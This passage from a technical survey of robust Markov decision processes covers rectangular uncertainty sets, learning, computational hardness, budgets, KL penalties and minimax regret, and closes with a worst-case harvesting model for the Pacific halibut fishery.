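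A *stationary* policy uses the same rule on every visit, whatever has happened before. If it takes action 1 with probability $x$, nature holds the chance of success to the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. The best choice is $x = 1/2$, which succeeds on half of the visits. Rewards arrive in periods 1, 3, 5 and so on, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the guaranteed total is

$$\frac12\,(\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \cdots) = \frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 2.37.$$

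The recursion gives this value too. But a manager with a memory can toss a coin on the first visit and see what happens. If the action worked, the manager repeats it forever, and if not, switches to the other one forever. Every visit after the first then succeeds, and the guaranteed total is

$$\gamma\Bigl(\frac12 + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\Bigr) \approx 4.29.$$

No policy can guarantee more, because averaged over the two possible values of $p$, the first visit succeeds half the time whatever the manager does, and at best every later visit succeeds. A manager who knew $p$ from the start would collect 4.74, so not knowing it lowers the total by only 0.45.

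The set in this example is rectangular by state, since nature has a choice in only one state. The recursion fails because nature cannot change its choice between visits and cannot choose anything between 0 and 1. Dropping either restriction removes the gain from learning.

| What nature may do | Toss a coin on every visit | Learn from the first result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose $p=0$ or $p=1$ once | 2.37 | 4.29 |
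| Choose $p=0$ or $p=1$ afresh on each visit | 2.37 | 0.45 |
| Choose any $p$ from 0 to 1 once | 2.37 | 2.37 |

If nature may change $p$ between visits, it lets the manager learn that one action works and then reverses $p$ permanently. The learning policy succeeds at most on the first visit, with probability 1/2, and collects 0.45. If nature may choose any mixture, it sets $p = 1/2$, which makes both actions equally good and leaves the manager nothing to learn.

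Whether the manager should learn therefore depends on what causes the uncertainty. If the cause is an unknown but constant feature of the system, such as the growth rate of a fish species, the recursion undervalues policies that adapt to observations. If conditions can change, a policy that relies on early results can do much worse than one that ignores them. According to Wang and colleagues, a nature that can react to past events is the better model if hidden variables drive the real system, because the system's behaviour then seems to depend on its history.

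### Memory and the recursion

Wang and colleagues worked out when the recursion still gives the right answer despite such differences in memory. The manager's rule may depend on the whole history, on the current state and the date, or on the current state alone. Nature's rule has the same three options, which makes nine combinations. They checked all nine for four types of problem.

| Nature's set | Manager's decisions | Valid combinations | When the recursion fails |
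|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular by state and decision | Random or not | 9 of 9 | Never |
| Rectangular by state, convex | Random | 9 of 9 | Never |
| Rectangular by state, not convex | Random | 7 of 9 | Nature chooses once, and the manager's rule can vary with the date or history |
| Rectangular by state | Not random | 6 of 9 | The manager's rule can use more information than nature's |

They trace the failures to the manager's ability to learn about nature by experimenting. A manager can do this even with a rule that depends only on the date. In one of their examples, the recursion gives a value of 1, but the manager can guarantee 1.2 by taking action 1 in the first period, action 2 in the second and a fixed mixture afterwards. Although the manager keeps no record of events, action 1 always moves the system out of its starting state under one of nature's two models, so if the system is still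 there in the second period, nature must have chosen the other model.

Memory can also substitute for randomisation. In another example, the manager may not randomise, but the system first moves to one of two states with equal probability. The manager remembers which state occurred and takes action 1 from then on if it was the first, or action 2 if it was the second. A nature that doesn't remember the state cannot predict the action, so the manager gets the benefit of randomising.

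For a nature that chooses once, Wang and colleagues propose a policy that first tries every decision in every state and then follows the best policy for the estimated probabilities. Its shortfall, relative to the length of time that matters, vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1. The example with two actions shows why. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the learner still gives up only about half a unit of reward, but out of almost 50 instead of 4.74. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) considers the long-run average reward, which is not affected by reward lost during a finite period of learning. It proves that any learning algorithm whose total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of periods can be turned into an optimal robust policy.

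The policy of Wang and colleagues requires that the manager can get from any state to any other under every model nature may choose. A fishery that may not recover from a collapse violates this condition. Trying every decision in every state of such a fishery could destroy the stock before the manager learns how to protect it.

### One parameter that governs two states

The recursion can also fail if the same unknown quantity affects several states. Grand-Clément shows this with an example in which only the first period counts. Nature chooses one number $p$ between 0 and 1, which applies in two possible starting states, A and B. In state A, the manager has one sensible action, with an expected reward of $1-p$. In state B, the manager can take a safe action that pays 0 or a gamble with an expected reward of $2p-1$.

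A manager who certainly starts in B should play safe, since nature can set $p = 0$ and make the gamble lose 1. But suppose the manager is equally likely to start in A or B. Gambling half the time in B then gives an expected reward of

$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1) = \tfrac14,$$

whatever $p$ is. A high $p$ hurts the manager in A and helps in B, so the gamble works as insurance. Playing safe in B guarantees nothing, because nature can set $p=1$. No policy is therefore best for every starting distribution, even though the manager observes the starting state before acting.

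The recursion does not account for the insurance because it computes a separate worst case for each state. It uses $p=1$ in A and $p=0$ in B, which cannot both be true, and assigns a value of $-\tfrac14$ to gambling half the time. The resulting policy is to play safe, which guarantees a value of 0.

The same problem arises in the reservoir example if one unknown inflow distribution applies at every level. Suppose the reservoir is equally likely to start full or empty, and nature may again move a probability of 0.3. The recursion's policy releases two units from a full reservoir with probability 2/5 and guarantees an average cost of at most 2.52. Always releasing one unit from a full reservoir guarantees at most 2.4. Because the reservoir may start empty, nature does the most damage by making droughts more likely, and holding a unit back protects the manager against a drought. If the reservoir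 is certain to start full, releasing two units with probability 2/5 is again the best policy.

### Time consistency

In these examples, the manager prefers to gamble half the time in B before knowing whether the start is A or B, but a manager who recomputes the worst case over the same set of values of $p$ on arriving in B prefers to play safe. The original plan is not *time consistent*, because the manager's preferences change even though nothing unexpected has happened. Switching to safe play lowers the overall guarantee from $\tfrac14$ to 0, so the manager has to commit to the plan in advance to keep its benefit.

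The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced rectangular sets in 2003 to prevent such reversals. They wanted a decision-maker with a set of prior probabilities to update them and still agree with earlier plans. Shapiro, in *Rectangular sets of probability measures*, turns this into a definition. For a total cost $C$ over two periods and a first disturbance $w_1$, any set $\mathcal{M}$ of distributions over the whole sequence satisfies

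$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_Q[C] \;\le\; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_Q\Bigl[\,\max_{Q'\in\mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_{Q'}[C \mid w_1]\Bigr].$$

On the left, nature chooses one distribution at the start. On the right, it may choose again after the first disturbance, as it does in the recursion. Shapiro calls the set rectangular if the two sides are equal for every cost function under consideration.

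The set of all distributions on a list of outcomes passes this test, since nature picks the worst sequence. Most other sets fail for some cost functions, but they may pass for the ones a planner cares about. Suppose the planner knows only that each period's disturbance is independent, lies in a given interval and has a given mean. If the total cost is a convex function of the disturbances, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the two ends of the interval, whatever happened earlier. Nature then has no reason to choose again, so the recursion gives the right answer.

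When the recursion gives the wrong answer for an uncertainty set, a planner can still use it. Doing so amounts to enlarging the set until it is rectangular, which makes the plan time consistent but the guarantee more pessimistic. Some constraints that link periods, such as limits on the number of bad periods, can instead be handled with less added pessimism by adding a counter to the state.

### Why general sets are hard

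Solving the problem without enlarging the set can be computationally intractable, even if the manager has no decisions to make. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and co-authors that computing the worst-case value of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every such problem would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method. One of these is the *Hamiltonian cycle* problem, which is to decide whether a traveller on a map of one-way roads can visit every town exactly once and return to the first.

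The proof turns the map into a robust evaluation problem:

1. Each of the $n$ towns becomes a state, and the system starts in the first town. The manager receives a reward of 1 for every period spent there.
2. Nature chooses the probabilities of moving along each road. The probabilities of leaving a town must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of entering it from all the others, including any road from the town to itself.
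3. Nature wants to keep the system away from the first town for as long as possible. The rule about entering probabilities implies that the average time before it returns is at most $n$ periods.
4. The total discounted reward is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. Nature can reach this minimum only if every return takes exactly $n$ periods, which is possible only if the map has a complete tour.

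With five towns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst-case value is 2.44 if a tour exists and higher if not. A loop through only four towns, for example, gives 2.91. Anyone who could compute the worst-case value could therefore tell whether the map has a tour.

The rule about entering probabilities makes the problem hard because it links nature's choices in different towns. Without it, the set would be rectangular, and an ordinary dynamic program would find the worst case quickly. The set is otherwise simple, since it is convex and defined by a few linear constraints.

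### The only sets that always work

In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved that the recursion gives the right answer for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the uncertainty set is rectangular by state or by state and decision. Researchers have looked for sets that link states and still allow a recursion, but this result rules them out in general.

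Their proof uses a condition that they call simultaneous solvability. Each possible transition has a number that measures how good it is for the manager, and these numbers determine which of nature's distributions are worst for the manager in each state. The condition holds if, for every choice of numbers, a single model in the set has a worst distribution in every state.

A convex set that isn't rectangular by state always violates this condition. It excludes some model that combines distributions the set allows in each state separately. Because the set is convex, some weighted sum of the probabilities is lower for the excluded model than for every model in the set. Suppose these weights are used as the numbers. A model in the set that was worst in every state would then have a weighted sum no higher than the excluded model's, so no such model exists.

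If a set isn't convex, the requirement applies to the set of all mixtures of its members. Grand-Clément adds that, among closed convex sets with at least two states and two decisions, only those that are rectangular by state have, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, a policy that is best from every starting distribution. The example with states A and B is therefore typical of sets that link states.

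The theorem leaves room for exceptions when the rewards have a special form. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, studied sets built from a small number $r$ of *factors*, each of which is a distribution over next states. Every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of the factors:

$$P(x' \mid x,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \phi_i(x,u)\, w_i(x').$$

An uncertainty set is *r-rectangular* if the weights $\phi_i$ are known and nature chooses each factor $w_i$ from its own set, independently of the others. With two states, one decision and one factor, both states must have the same transition distribution, so the set isn't rectangular by state. Goyal and Grand-Clement nevertheless found an efficient recursion and proved that some deterministic policy is optimal.

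The recursion works if rewards depend on the current state and decision but not on the next state. The harm a factor does then depends only on the values of the next states, which don't depend on the current state. The same version of a factor is therefore worst in every state, so nature loses nothing by having to use one version everywhere. In the reservoir, the worst version can differ between states, since an empty reservoir is most vulnerable to drought and a full one may be most vulnerable to flood.

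This agreement also limits what factor sets can achieve. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that a factor set gives every stationary policy the same worst-case value as the smallest rectangular set containing it. In the experiments of Goyal and Grand-Clement, factor sets led to better policies than sets that were rectangular by state. The improvement must have come from the size and shape of the sets compared, because linking the states makes no difference by itself.

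### Gradient methods without a recursion

The planner can also abandon the recursion and improve a policy in small steps. At each step, the planner finds the worst model for the current policy and adjusts the policy to reduce its cost under that model. This requires only a way to find the worst model. If the list of models is short, the planner can try each one.

Several papers claimed that this method always approaches the best policy. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, showed that it can fail to, and that an earlier paper by Kitamura made the same error. Their counterexample has three states, two actions and only two models. Always taking action 2 has a worst-case cost of 0.505, while always taking action 1 has a worst-case cost of 0.1. But any small change from always taking action 2 raises the worst-case cost, so a planner who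 starts there and takes small steps never leaves that policy.

Kitamura and colleagues also proved that finding even a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard when nature chooses from a finite list of models, although evaluating any given policy is then easy. The method does work when every policy has a unique worst model, when the set of models is rectangular by state and decision, or when the set is r-rectangular. It is an open question whether the method works for all sets that are rectangular by state, although the recursion solves those problems when the sets are convex.

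## Ways to limit nature's power: budgets, penalties and regret

The main objection to robust planning is that it prepares for an implausibly bad case. A rectangular uncertainty set lets nature choose the most harmful probabilities in every state and every period, however much harm it has already done. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, call this "an event that rarely happens in practice". Suppose a system has ten states, and in each one there is a 5% chance that the true probabilities are as harmful as the set allows. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are that harmful is about one in ten trillion.

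Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, argue that policies optimized for the worst case can perform poorly in most of the scenarios that might occur. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, add that the hardest environments largely determine the policy even if a few observations would quickly rule them out. The worst-case guarantee still holds, but ranking policies by their worst cases can mislead if those cases are absurd.

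A smaller radius for the uncertainty set limits the harm nature can do in each period, but nature still does the most harm the set allows every time. Other methods cap the number of bad periods, penalize nature for departing from the nominal distribution, or compare a policy's performance with what the manager could have achieved instead.

### A budget of bad periods

In the reservoir example, a season without a release costs 3 and each spilled unit costs 2. Treat an inflow of 1 as normal and inflows of 0 and 2 as extreme, and suppose nature may produce at most $K$ extreme inflows over the whole horizon. This rule links the periods, because a flood this season leaves nature with fewer extremes for later. The recursion therefore needs the remaining budget $b$ as part of the state. With $\hat w$ for the normal inflow, the lowest cost that the manager can guarantee from period $t$ onwards is

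$$J_t(x,b) = \min_u \max\Bigl\{\, g(x,u,\hat w) + J_{t+1}\bigl(f(x,u,\hat w),\,b\bigr),\;\; \max_{w}\bigl[\,g(x,u,w) + J_{t+1}\bigl(f(x,u,w),\,b-1\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

when $b \ge 1$. When $b = 0$, only the first term in the braces remains. Nature now has to weigh the harm that an extreme inflow does today against the harm it could do later. As before, dropping the minimum gives the worst case of a fixed policy.

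Starting from a full reservoir, releasing one unit in each of two seasons has a worst-case cost of 4, which occurs when both seasons flood. If only one extreme inflow is allowed, the worst-case cost falls to 2. A flood in either season spills one unit, and the normal inflow in the other season replaces the unit released. The robust policy also has a worst-case cost of 2, so the two policies now tie.

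The table gives the worst costs over five seasons, again from a full reservoir.

| Extreme seasons allowed | Best possible guarantee | Release one unit | Release everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 12 |

With four or fewer extreme seasons, no policy has a better guarantee than the habit. Its disadvantage in the unrestricted problem came from a flood in every season. Releasing everything has a higher worst cost at every budget above zero, so the objection to it doesn't depend on an extreme view of nature.

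A drawback of budgets is that once nature has used its budget up, the manager plans as if no more extremes were possible. Emptying a full reservoir then seems as safe as holding a unit back, although a drought would still cost 3. If dry years tend to follow one another, the plan becomes less cautious when another drought is most likely.

Mannor and colleagues count rewards and apply the budget to probabilities. The nominal probabilities hold except in a limited number of periods, when nature may replace them with others from the uncertainty set. The manager learns after each period whether nature has done so. The computation then grows only in proportion to the budget. In another version, small departures use up only a fraction of a unit of the budget, for systems that often differ slightly from the estimate but rarely differ greatly.

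The problem is much harder if nature must choose in advance which states will depart from their nominal probabilities and the manager cannot see the choice. Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even if each state's possible parameters lie on a single line segment. The problem becomes tractable again if only the rewards are uncertain.

One test of the adaptive version simulates a shop that orders stock for 100 days. On average ten customers come each day, but occasionally 20 arrive at once. With a budget close to the expected number of these rushes, the policy earned about as much as the optimal policy for the true rush probability. A policy that ignored rushes and one that allowed for a rush every day both earned less. The test favours the method somewhat, because the simulated rushes occurred independently, which is also the assumption used to justify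 the budget.

### k-rectangular sets

A budget works because one number summarises everything about nature's past choices that matters for the future. A *k-rectangular* set generalises this to other constraints. Suppose the system visits each state at most once. Nature's earlier choices may restrict its options in the remaining states. The set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, those earlier choices can lead to at most $k$ different sets of options.

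If the set is rectangular by state, nature's past choices never restrict later ones, so $k = 1$. With a budget of $K$ departures, $k = K+1$, because the remaining budget can be any whole number from 0 to $K$. Grand-Clément shows that the planner can add the current set of options to the state and then solve an ordinary rectangular problem with at most $k$ times as many states. This is consistent with the proof that only rectangular sets allow a recursion in general, because the enlarged problem has a rectangular set.

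The number $k$ can be large. Suppose nature must take all its probabilities from one of ten climate models, each with its own rectangular set. If the sets overlap, nature's past choices may be consistent with any nonempty combination of the ten models, so $k$ can be as high as $2^{10}-1 = 1{,}023$.

More basically, as Grand-Clément emphasises, the manager must observe which probabilities nature chose, but a dry year doesn't reveal whether the probability of drought was 0.1 or 0.3. This problem doesn't arise for the reservoir, because its budget counts inflows, which the manager can measure. Mannor and colleagues suggest using the method where a visible event, such as a storm or a market crash, marks each departure, or where the manager can count any very unlikely outcome as one. It is also unclear how to extend k-rectangular sets to infinite horizons, in which the system returns to the same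 states.

### Charging nature for each departure

Instead of forbidding distributions outside a set, the planner can allow all of them and charge nature for moving away from the nominal distribution $q$. Let $c_w$ be the total cost of outcome $w$. With a price of $\lambda$ per unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence, nature chooses $p$ to maximise

$$\sum_w p(w)\,c_w - \lambda\,D(p\,\|\,q).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ played the same role in the inner problem for a Kullback-Leibler set, but the planner now fixes it instead of searching for it. Nature's best reply is again to make $p(w)$ proportional to $q(w)\,e^{c_w/\lambda}$. With $\alpha = 1/\lambda$, the penalised cost is then

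$$\frac1\alpha \ln \sum_w q(w)\,e^{\alpha c_w}.$$

The decision that minimises this expression also minimises the expected value of $e^{\alpha c_w}$. A manager who trusts the nominal distribution completely but has an *exponential utility*, which gives large costs disproportionate weight, would therefore make the same decision. Planning with such a utility is called *risk-sensitive control*. Since doubt about the probabilities and dislike of risk can lead to identical decisions, an observer could not tell from those decisions which one motivated the manager.

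With the nominal probabilities of 0.1 for a drought and 0.3 for a flood, releasing two units from a full reservoir costs 3 in a drought, and releasing one costs 2 in a flood. The two penalised costs are

$$\frac1\alpha \ln\bigl(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{3\alpha}\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac1\alpha \ln\bigl(0.7 + 0.3\,e^{2\alpha}\bigr).$$

With $y = e^{\alpha}$, they are equal when $y^3 - 3y^2 + 2 = 0$, which factors into $(y-1)(y^2-2y-2) = 0$. The solution above 1 is $y = 1+\sqrt3$, so the choice switches from releasing two units to releasing one at $\alpha = \ln(1+\sqrt3) \approx 1.005$.

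| Weight $\alpha$ | Release 2 | Release 1 | Better release |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 1.005 | 1.07 | 1.07 | either |
| 2 | 1.86 | 1.42 | 1 |
| very large | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1 |

A very small weight penalises departures from the estimate so heavily that the result is the average-case policy, while a very large weight barely penalises them and gives Wald's rule. In between, the planner gets a guarantee that weakens gradually as the estimate gets worse, since the expected cost under any distribution $p$ is at most the penalised cost plus $\lambda\,D(p\,\|\,q)$. For example, $\lambda = 2$ when $\alpha = 0.5$. If the true drought probability is 0.2 and the other two probabilities shrink in proportion, the divergence is about 0.044, so the expected cost of releasing two units is at most 0.69, compared with an actual value of 0.6.

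The penalty needs no extra state variable. Because $e^{\alpha(a+b)} = e^{\alpha a}e^{\alpha b}$, the exponential of a total cost splits into one factor per period, and the recursion is

$$V_t(x) = \min_u \frac1\alpha \ln \sum_w q(w)\,\exp\Bigl(\alpha\bigl[\,g(x,u,w) + V_{t+1}(f(x,u,w))\bigr]\Bigr).$$

According to Grand-Clément, under fairly general conditions, the exponential criterion and its two limits, the mean and the worst outcome, are the only criteria that depend solely on the distribution of the total cost and still split by period. Discounting complicates the match, because if the manager applies the exponential to the total discounted cost, the effective weight shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ each period, whereas the discounted version of this recursion keeps it constant.

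Other measures of risk correspond to uncertainty sets instead of prices. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) shows that in some cases the robust problem, stated in costs, is the same as minimising a *coherent risk measure*, a score for random costs that satisfies certain consistency rules. One such measure is the average cost over the worst 20% of cases. It equals the worst expected cost when nature may multiply any probability by at most 5. If the measure is applied to the total cost, the limit of 5 covers the whole sequence of outcomes, so nature has a budget that it uses up over time. If it is applied separately in each of ten seasons, nature can multiply the probability of a sequence by as much as $5^{10}$, or almost ten million. The second version gives an ordinary rectangular problem, but it is far more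 pessimistic.

Economists know the penalty method mainly from Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) describes a decision-maker who has one approximating model and fears that the data come from a nearby, unspecified one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models is limited. The paper links several games against nature under this limit to maxmin expected utility, in which a decision-maker maximises the lowest expected utility over a set of distributions, and to a recursive form of risk-sensitive control.

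Their framework suits models with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed shocks, because nature's best reply is then another normal distribution. However, the penalty must not be too small. If a standard normal shock $w$ causes a cost of $w^2$, the penalised cost is infinite for every $\alpha$ of at least 1/2, and no policy that leaves the manager exposed to the shock has any guarantee.

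### Regret and the choice of a benchmark

Maximin compares outcomes in absolute terms, so conditions that are bad under every policy can dominate the comparison. *Regret* instead measures how much more the manager could have achieved by knowing the conditions in advance. The *minimax regret* rule chooses the decision with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose a safe option always pays 1, and a bold one pays 10 in good conditions and 0 in bad ones.

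| Option | Good conditions | Bad conditions | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Bold | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under maximin, the manager chooses the safe option to avoid a payoff of 0. Under minimax regret, the manager chooses the bold option, because it earns at most 1 less than the safe option, while the safe option can earn 9 less than the bold one. If the manager may randomise and nature's choice can't depend on the draw, choosing the bold option with probability 0.9 reduces the largest expected regret to 0.9.

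With a full reservoir and two seasons left, a manager who knew the inflows could always avoid any cost. Regret therefore equals cost, and releasing one unit is best under both rules. With an empty reservoir, two dry seasons cost 6, but the regret is zero because no decision could have helped.

Regret also depends on which alternatives the manager counts. Suppose a third option loses 5 in good conditions and pays 11 in bad ones. Its largest regret is 15, so the manager won't choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret of the safe option to 10 and of the bold option to 11, so the manager now prefers the safe one. Under maximin, adding an option that the manager doesn't choose never changes how the others rank.

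### Why regret does not split by period

In problems with several periods, this dependence on the alternatives can make a manager abandon a plan even though he has learned nothing new. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) illustrates this with a student who has an exam in two days. The numbers below satisfy the paper's conditions. Each day of play is worth 4. If the exam turns out to be hard, studying on both days earns 10, and not studying at all loses 6.

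| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 8 | 2 | 8 |

The student plans to play on the first day and study on the second. By the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible. If the student measures regret only against the remaining options, the largest regret is 4 for studying and 2 for playing, so the student plays again. If the student keeps studying on both days as a benchmark, the largest regrets remain 6 for studying and 8 for playing, so studying is still best.

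A backward recursion compares only the options available from each state onwards, which was the student's mistake. Halpern and Leung prove that keeping all the original options in the comparison prevents such reversals if no new information arrives. If new information does arrive, keeping them is still necessary, but the beliefs must also satisfy a condition similar to rectangularity.

Rigter and colleagues nevertheless propose a recursion for regret. They count costs and compare a policy with the best policy for the true model, not with hindsight about every random outcome. Let $V^*(x)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $x$ under a given model. The loss from decision $u$ is then

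$$\text{gap}(x,u) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,g(x,u,w) + V^*(x')\bigr] - V^*(x),$$

where $x'$ is the next state. Adding up the expected gaps along a policy's path gives its regret exactly, as long as the model stays the same. To minimise the worst regret, Rigter and colleagues let nature choose a new model at each step, and they state that this is exact if the uncertainties are independent.

A small example shows that it can fail. A manager has one block of water to sell and wants the highest payment. The manager can hold an auction now, which pays 0 or 8, or wait. Next season, a manager who waited can sell under a contract that pays 4, or refuse it and hold an auction the season after that, which pays 0 or 10. The two auction prices are independent, and the manager learns each one only after the sale.

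Waiting for the contract has a largest regret of 6, which occurs if the last auction would have paid 10. Holding out for the last auction has a largest regret of 8, and selling now has one of 10, so waiting for the contract is best. The recursion instead begins with next season's choice, where accepting the contract has a largest gap of 6 and refusing it has one of 4, so refusing is better. Waiting in the first place adds a gap of 4, and the total of 8 is still better than selling now. The recursion therefore leads to holding out for the last auction.

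It rejects the contract because it assigns that plan a regret of 10 instead of 6. It assumes that the last auction would pay 0 when it evaluates waiting, but 10 when it evaluates the contract. Independence doesn't prevent this, because every gap depends on $V^*$, which depends on all the later parts of the model. Engelen and colleagues prove that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard even for sets that are rectangular by state and decision, so a fast method that is always exact probably doesn't exist.

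If the uncertainties are linked, Rigter and colleagues let nature change the model only every $n$ steps. A larger $n$ makes the result more accurate but takes more computation.

Engelen and colleagues reduce regret by preparing several policies in advance and choosing among them as evidence accumulates. In one example, a device has an unknown error between 0 and 1, and its chance of success falls with the square of the distance between the error and the chosen setting. With one setting, the largest regret is 1/4. Three settings reduce this to 1/16 and five to 1/64, provided the best one is chosen. In a simulated data centre with uncertain cooling, the estimated regret fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. After 10,000 trials, a selection program identified the best of the ten policies only about half the time, but the policies it recommended performed almost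 as well as the best. The method suits problems where conditions are unknown but fixed and trials are cheap and safe.

### What the planner has to specify

For a budget, the planner has to say which periods count as normal and how many may be bad. Mannor and colleagues give a formula for the number. If bad periods occur independently and their expected number is $\mu$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ their number is at most

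$$\mu + \frac{L}{3}\Bigl(1 + \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{18\mu}{L}}\Bigr), \qquad L = \ln\frac1\delta.$$

With a 5% chance of a bad period in each of 100 periods, the formula gives a budget of 11 at 95% confidence, while an exact calculation gives 9. The reservoir has an extreme inflow in 40% of seasons, so over ten seasons the formula gives a budget of 9, which hardly restricts nature, while the exact figure is 7. Budgets therefore help most when bad periods are rare and the horizon is long. Mannor and colleagues favour budgets partly because they don't require a probability distribution over the unknown parameters.

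To use a penalty, the planner must choose a nominal distribution and a penalty weight. The weight is hard to judge directly, but the planner can check the distributions that nature chooses at that weight. At the weight where the reservoir decision switches, nature raises the drought probability from 0.1 to 0.69 if the manager releases two units, and the flood probability from 0.3 to 0.76 if the manager releases one. The divergences from the nominal distribution are 1.01 and 0.45. Twenty years of records would justify a 95% limit of only about 0.15, so a manager with such a record should use a higher weight and keep releasing two units. *Dynamic Games with Nature* (Xepapadeas, 2015) recommends penalties for environmental and resource management, where regulators often lack the information to assign probabilities, and applies them to international pollution control.

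Regret requires a list of alternatives and a set of models, but no budget or penalty. The comparison can be a ratio instead of a difference, which gives the *competitive ratio* used in allocation problems. Rigter and colleagues recommend minimax regret for decisions such as medical treatment, where regulators must examine a fixed policy before anyone uses it. It works poorly when an absolute loss matters more than a missed gain. In the earlier example, the bold option's regret is only 1, but it would be a bad choice for a manager who would go bankrupt if the payoff were 0.

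Some critics would rather have the planner state probabilities. Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, calls minimax methods "appealing shortcut approximations" to decisions based on the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a planner assigns personal probabilities and maximises expected utility. In the reservoir example, a planner who cared only about the average cost would need to judge only whether a drought is more than two thirds as likely as a flood, which is easier than choosing the right penalty for a unit of divergence. In larger problems, the planner would need a probability for every model that might be true, and those probabilities could affect the policy as much as the choice of a budget or a penalty.

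## Harvesting a fish stock under worst-case growth

In a study first presented in 2010, Ermon and colleagues applied the simplest form of worst-case planning to the Pacific halibut fishery off the west coast of North America. They used a range of possible growth conditions, with no probabilities, budgets or penalties. Their robust policy closes the fishery for years at a time and then takes a very large catch, whereas managers had traditionally taken a similar share of the stock every year. The robust policy earns far more in the model, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from planning for the worst, because the two policies also differ in other ways.

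### The fishery as a game

Let $x$ be the stock at the start of a year and $z$ the stock left after the harvest, so the catch is $x - z$. Next year's stock is $f(z,w)$, where nature chooses the growth conditions $w$ from an outcome set $W$.

The catch sells at a fixed price $p$ per pound. Catching one more pound costs $g(x)$ when the stock is $x$, and this cost rises as the stock falls, because boats need more effort to find scarce fish. Each year with a harvest also incurs a fixed cost $K$. Let $R$ be a function whose slope at $x$ is $p - g(x)$, the profit on one more pound. A harvest that reduces the stock from $x$ to $z$ then earns $R(x) - R(z) - K$.

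The study counts rewards, so the manager maximises and nature minimises. With $n$ years left and a discount factor $\gamma$, the highest total the manager can guarantee is

$$V_n(x) = \max_{0 \le z \le x} \Bigl[\, R(x) - R(z) - K\,\mathbf{1}[z<x] + \gamma \min_{w \in W} V_{n-1}\bigl(f(z,w)\bigr) \Bigr], \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[z<x]$ is 1 if the manager harvests and 0 otherwise.

### From K-concavity to two thresholds

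Collect everything that depends on the remaining stock in one function:

$$P(z) = -R(z) + \gamma \min_{w \in W} V_{n-1}\bigl(f(z,w)\bigr).$$

$P(z)$ is the guaranteed future value of the fish left in the sea, minus the profit from catching them now. Harvesting from $x$ down to $z$ changes the manager's total by $P(z) - P(x) - K$, so a harvest pays only if $P(z) > P(x) + K$ for some $z < x$.

If $P$ could rise and fall freely, the best rule might be to harvest at a stock of 180, wait at 200 and harvest again at 220. Ermon and colleagues exclude this with a property called *K-concavity*, a mirror image of the K-convexity that Herbert Scarf introduced in 1960 for inventory problems. A function $\beta$ is K-concave if, for all $x < y$ and all $b > 0$,

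$$\beta(x) \;\le\; K + \beta(y) - (y-x)\,\frac{\beta(y+b)-\beta(y)}{b}.$$

Without the $K$, the right-hand side is the height at $x$ of the straight line through the graph's points at $y$ and $y+b$. To the left of $y$, an ordinary concave function never rises above this line, while a K-concave function may rise above it by at most $K$.

Let $S$ be the stock at which $P$ is highest, and let $s$ be the first stock above $S$ at which $P$ has fallen to $P(S) - K$. K-concavity then settles what to do at every stock:

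- **Above $s$, the manager harvests down to $S$.** Suppose $P$ were higher at some $y > s$ than at $s$. The line through $s$ and $y$ would slope upwards, so its height at $S$ would be less than $P(s)$. K-concavity would then make $P(S)$ less than $K + P(s)$, but the two are equal by the definition of $s$. $P$ therefore never recovers above $s$, and a harvest down to $S$ covers the fixed cost.
- **Between $S$ and $s$, the manager waits.** $P$ is within $K$ of its peak, so no harvest can earn back the fixed cost.
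- **Below $S$, the manager also waits.** For a harvest from $y$ down to $x$, the line through $y$ and $S$ doesn't slope downwards, so its height at $x$ is at most $P(y)$. Hence $P(x) \le K + P(y)$, and the gain is at most $K$.

The planner needs only two numbers a year to apply the rule. Knowing the rule's form also speeds up the computation, because the planner can find $s$ by repeatedly halving an interval instead of searching for the best harvest at every stock.

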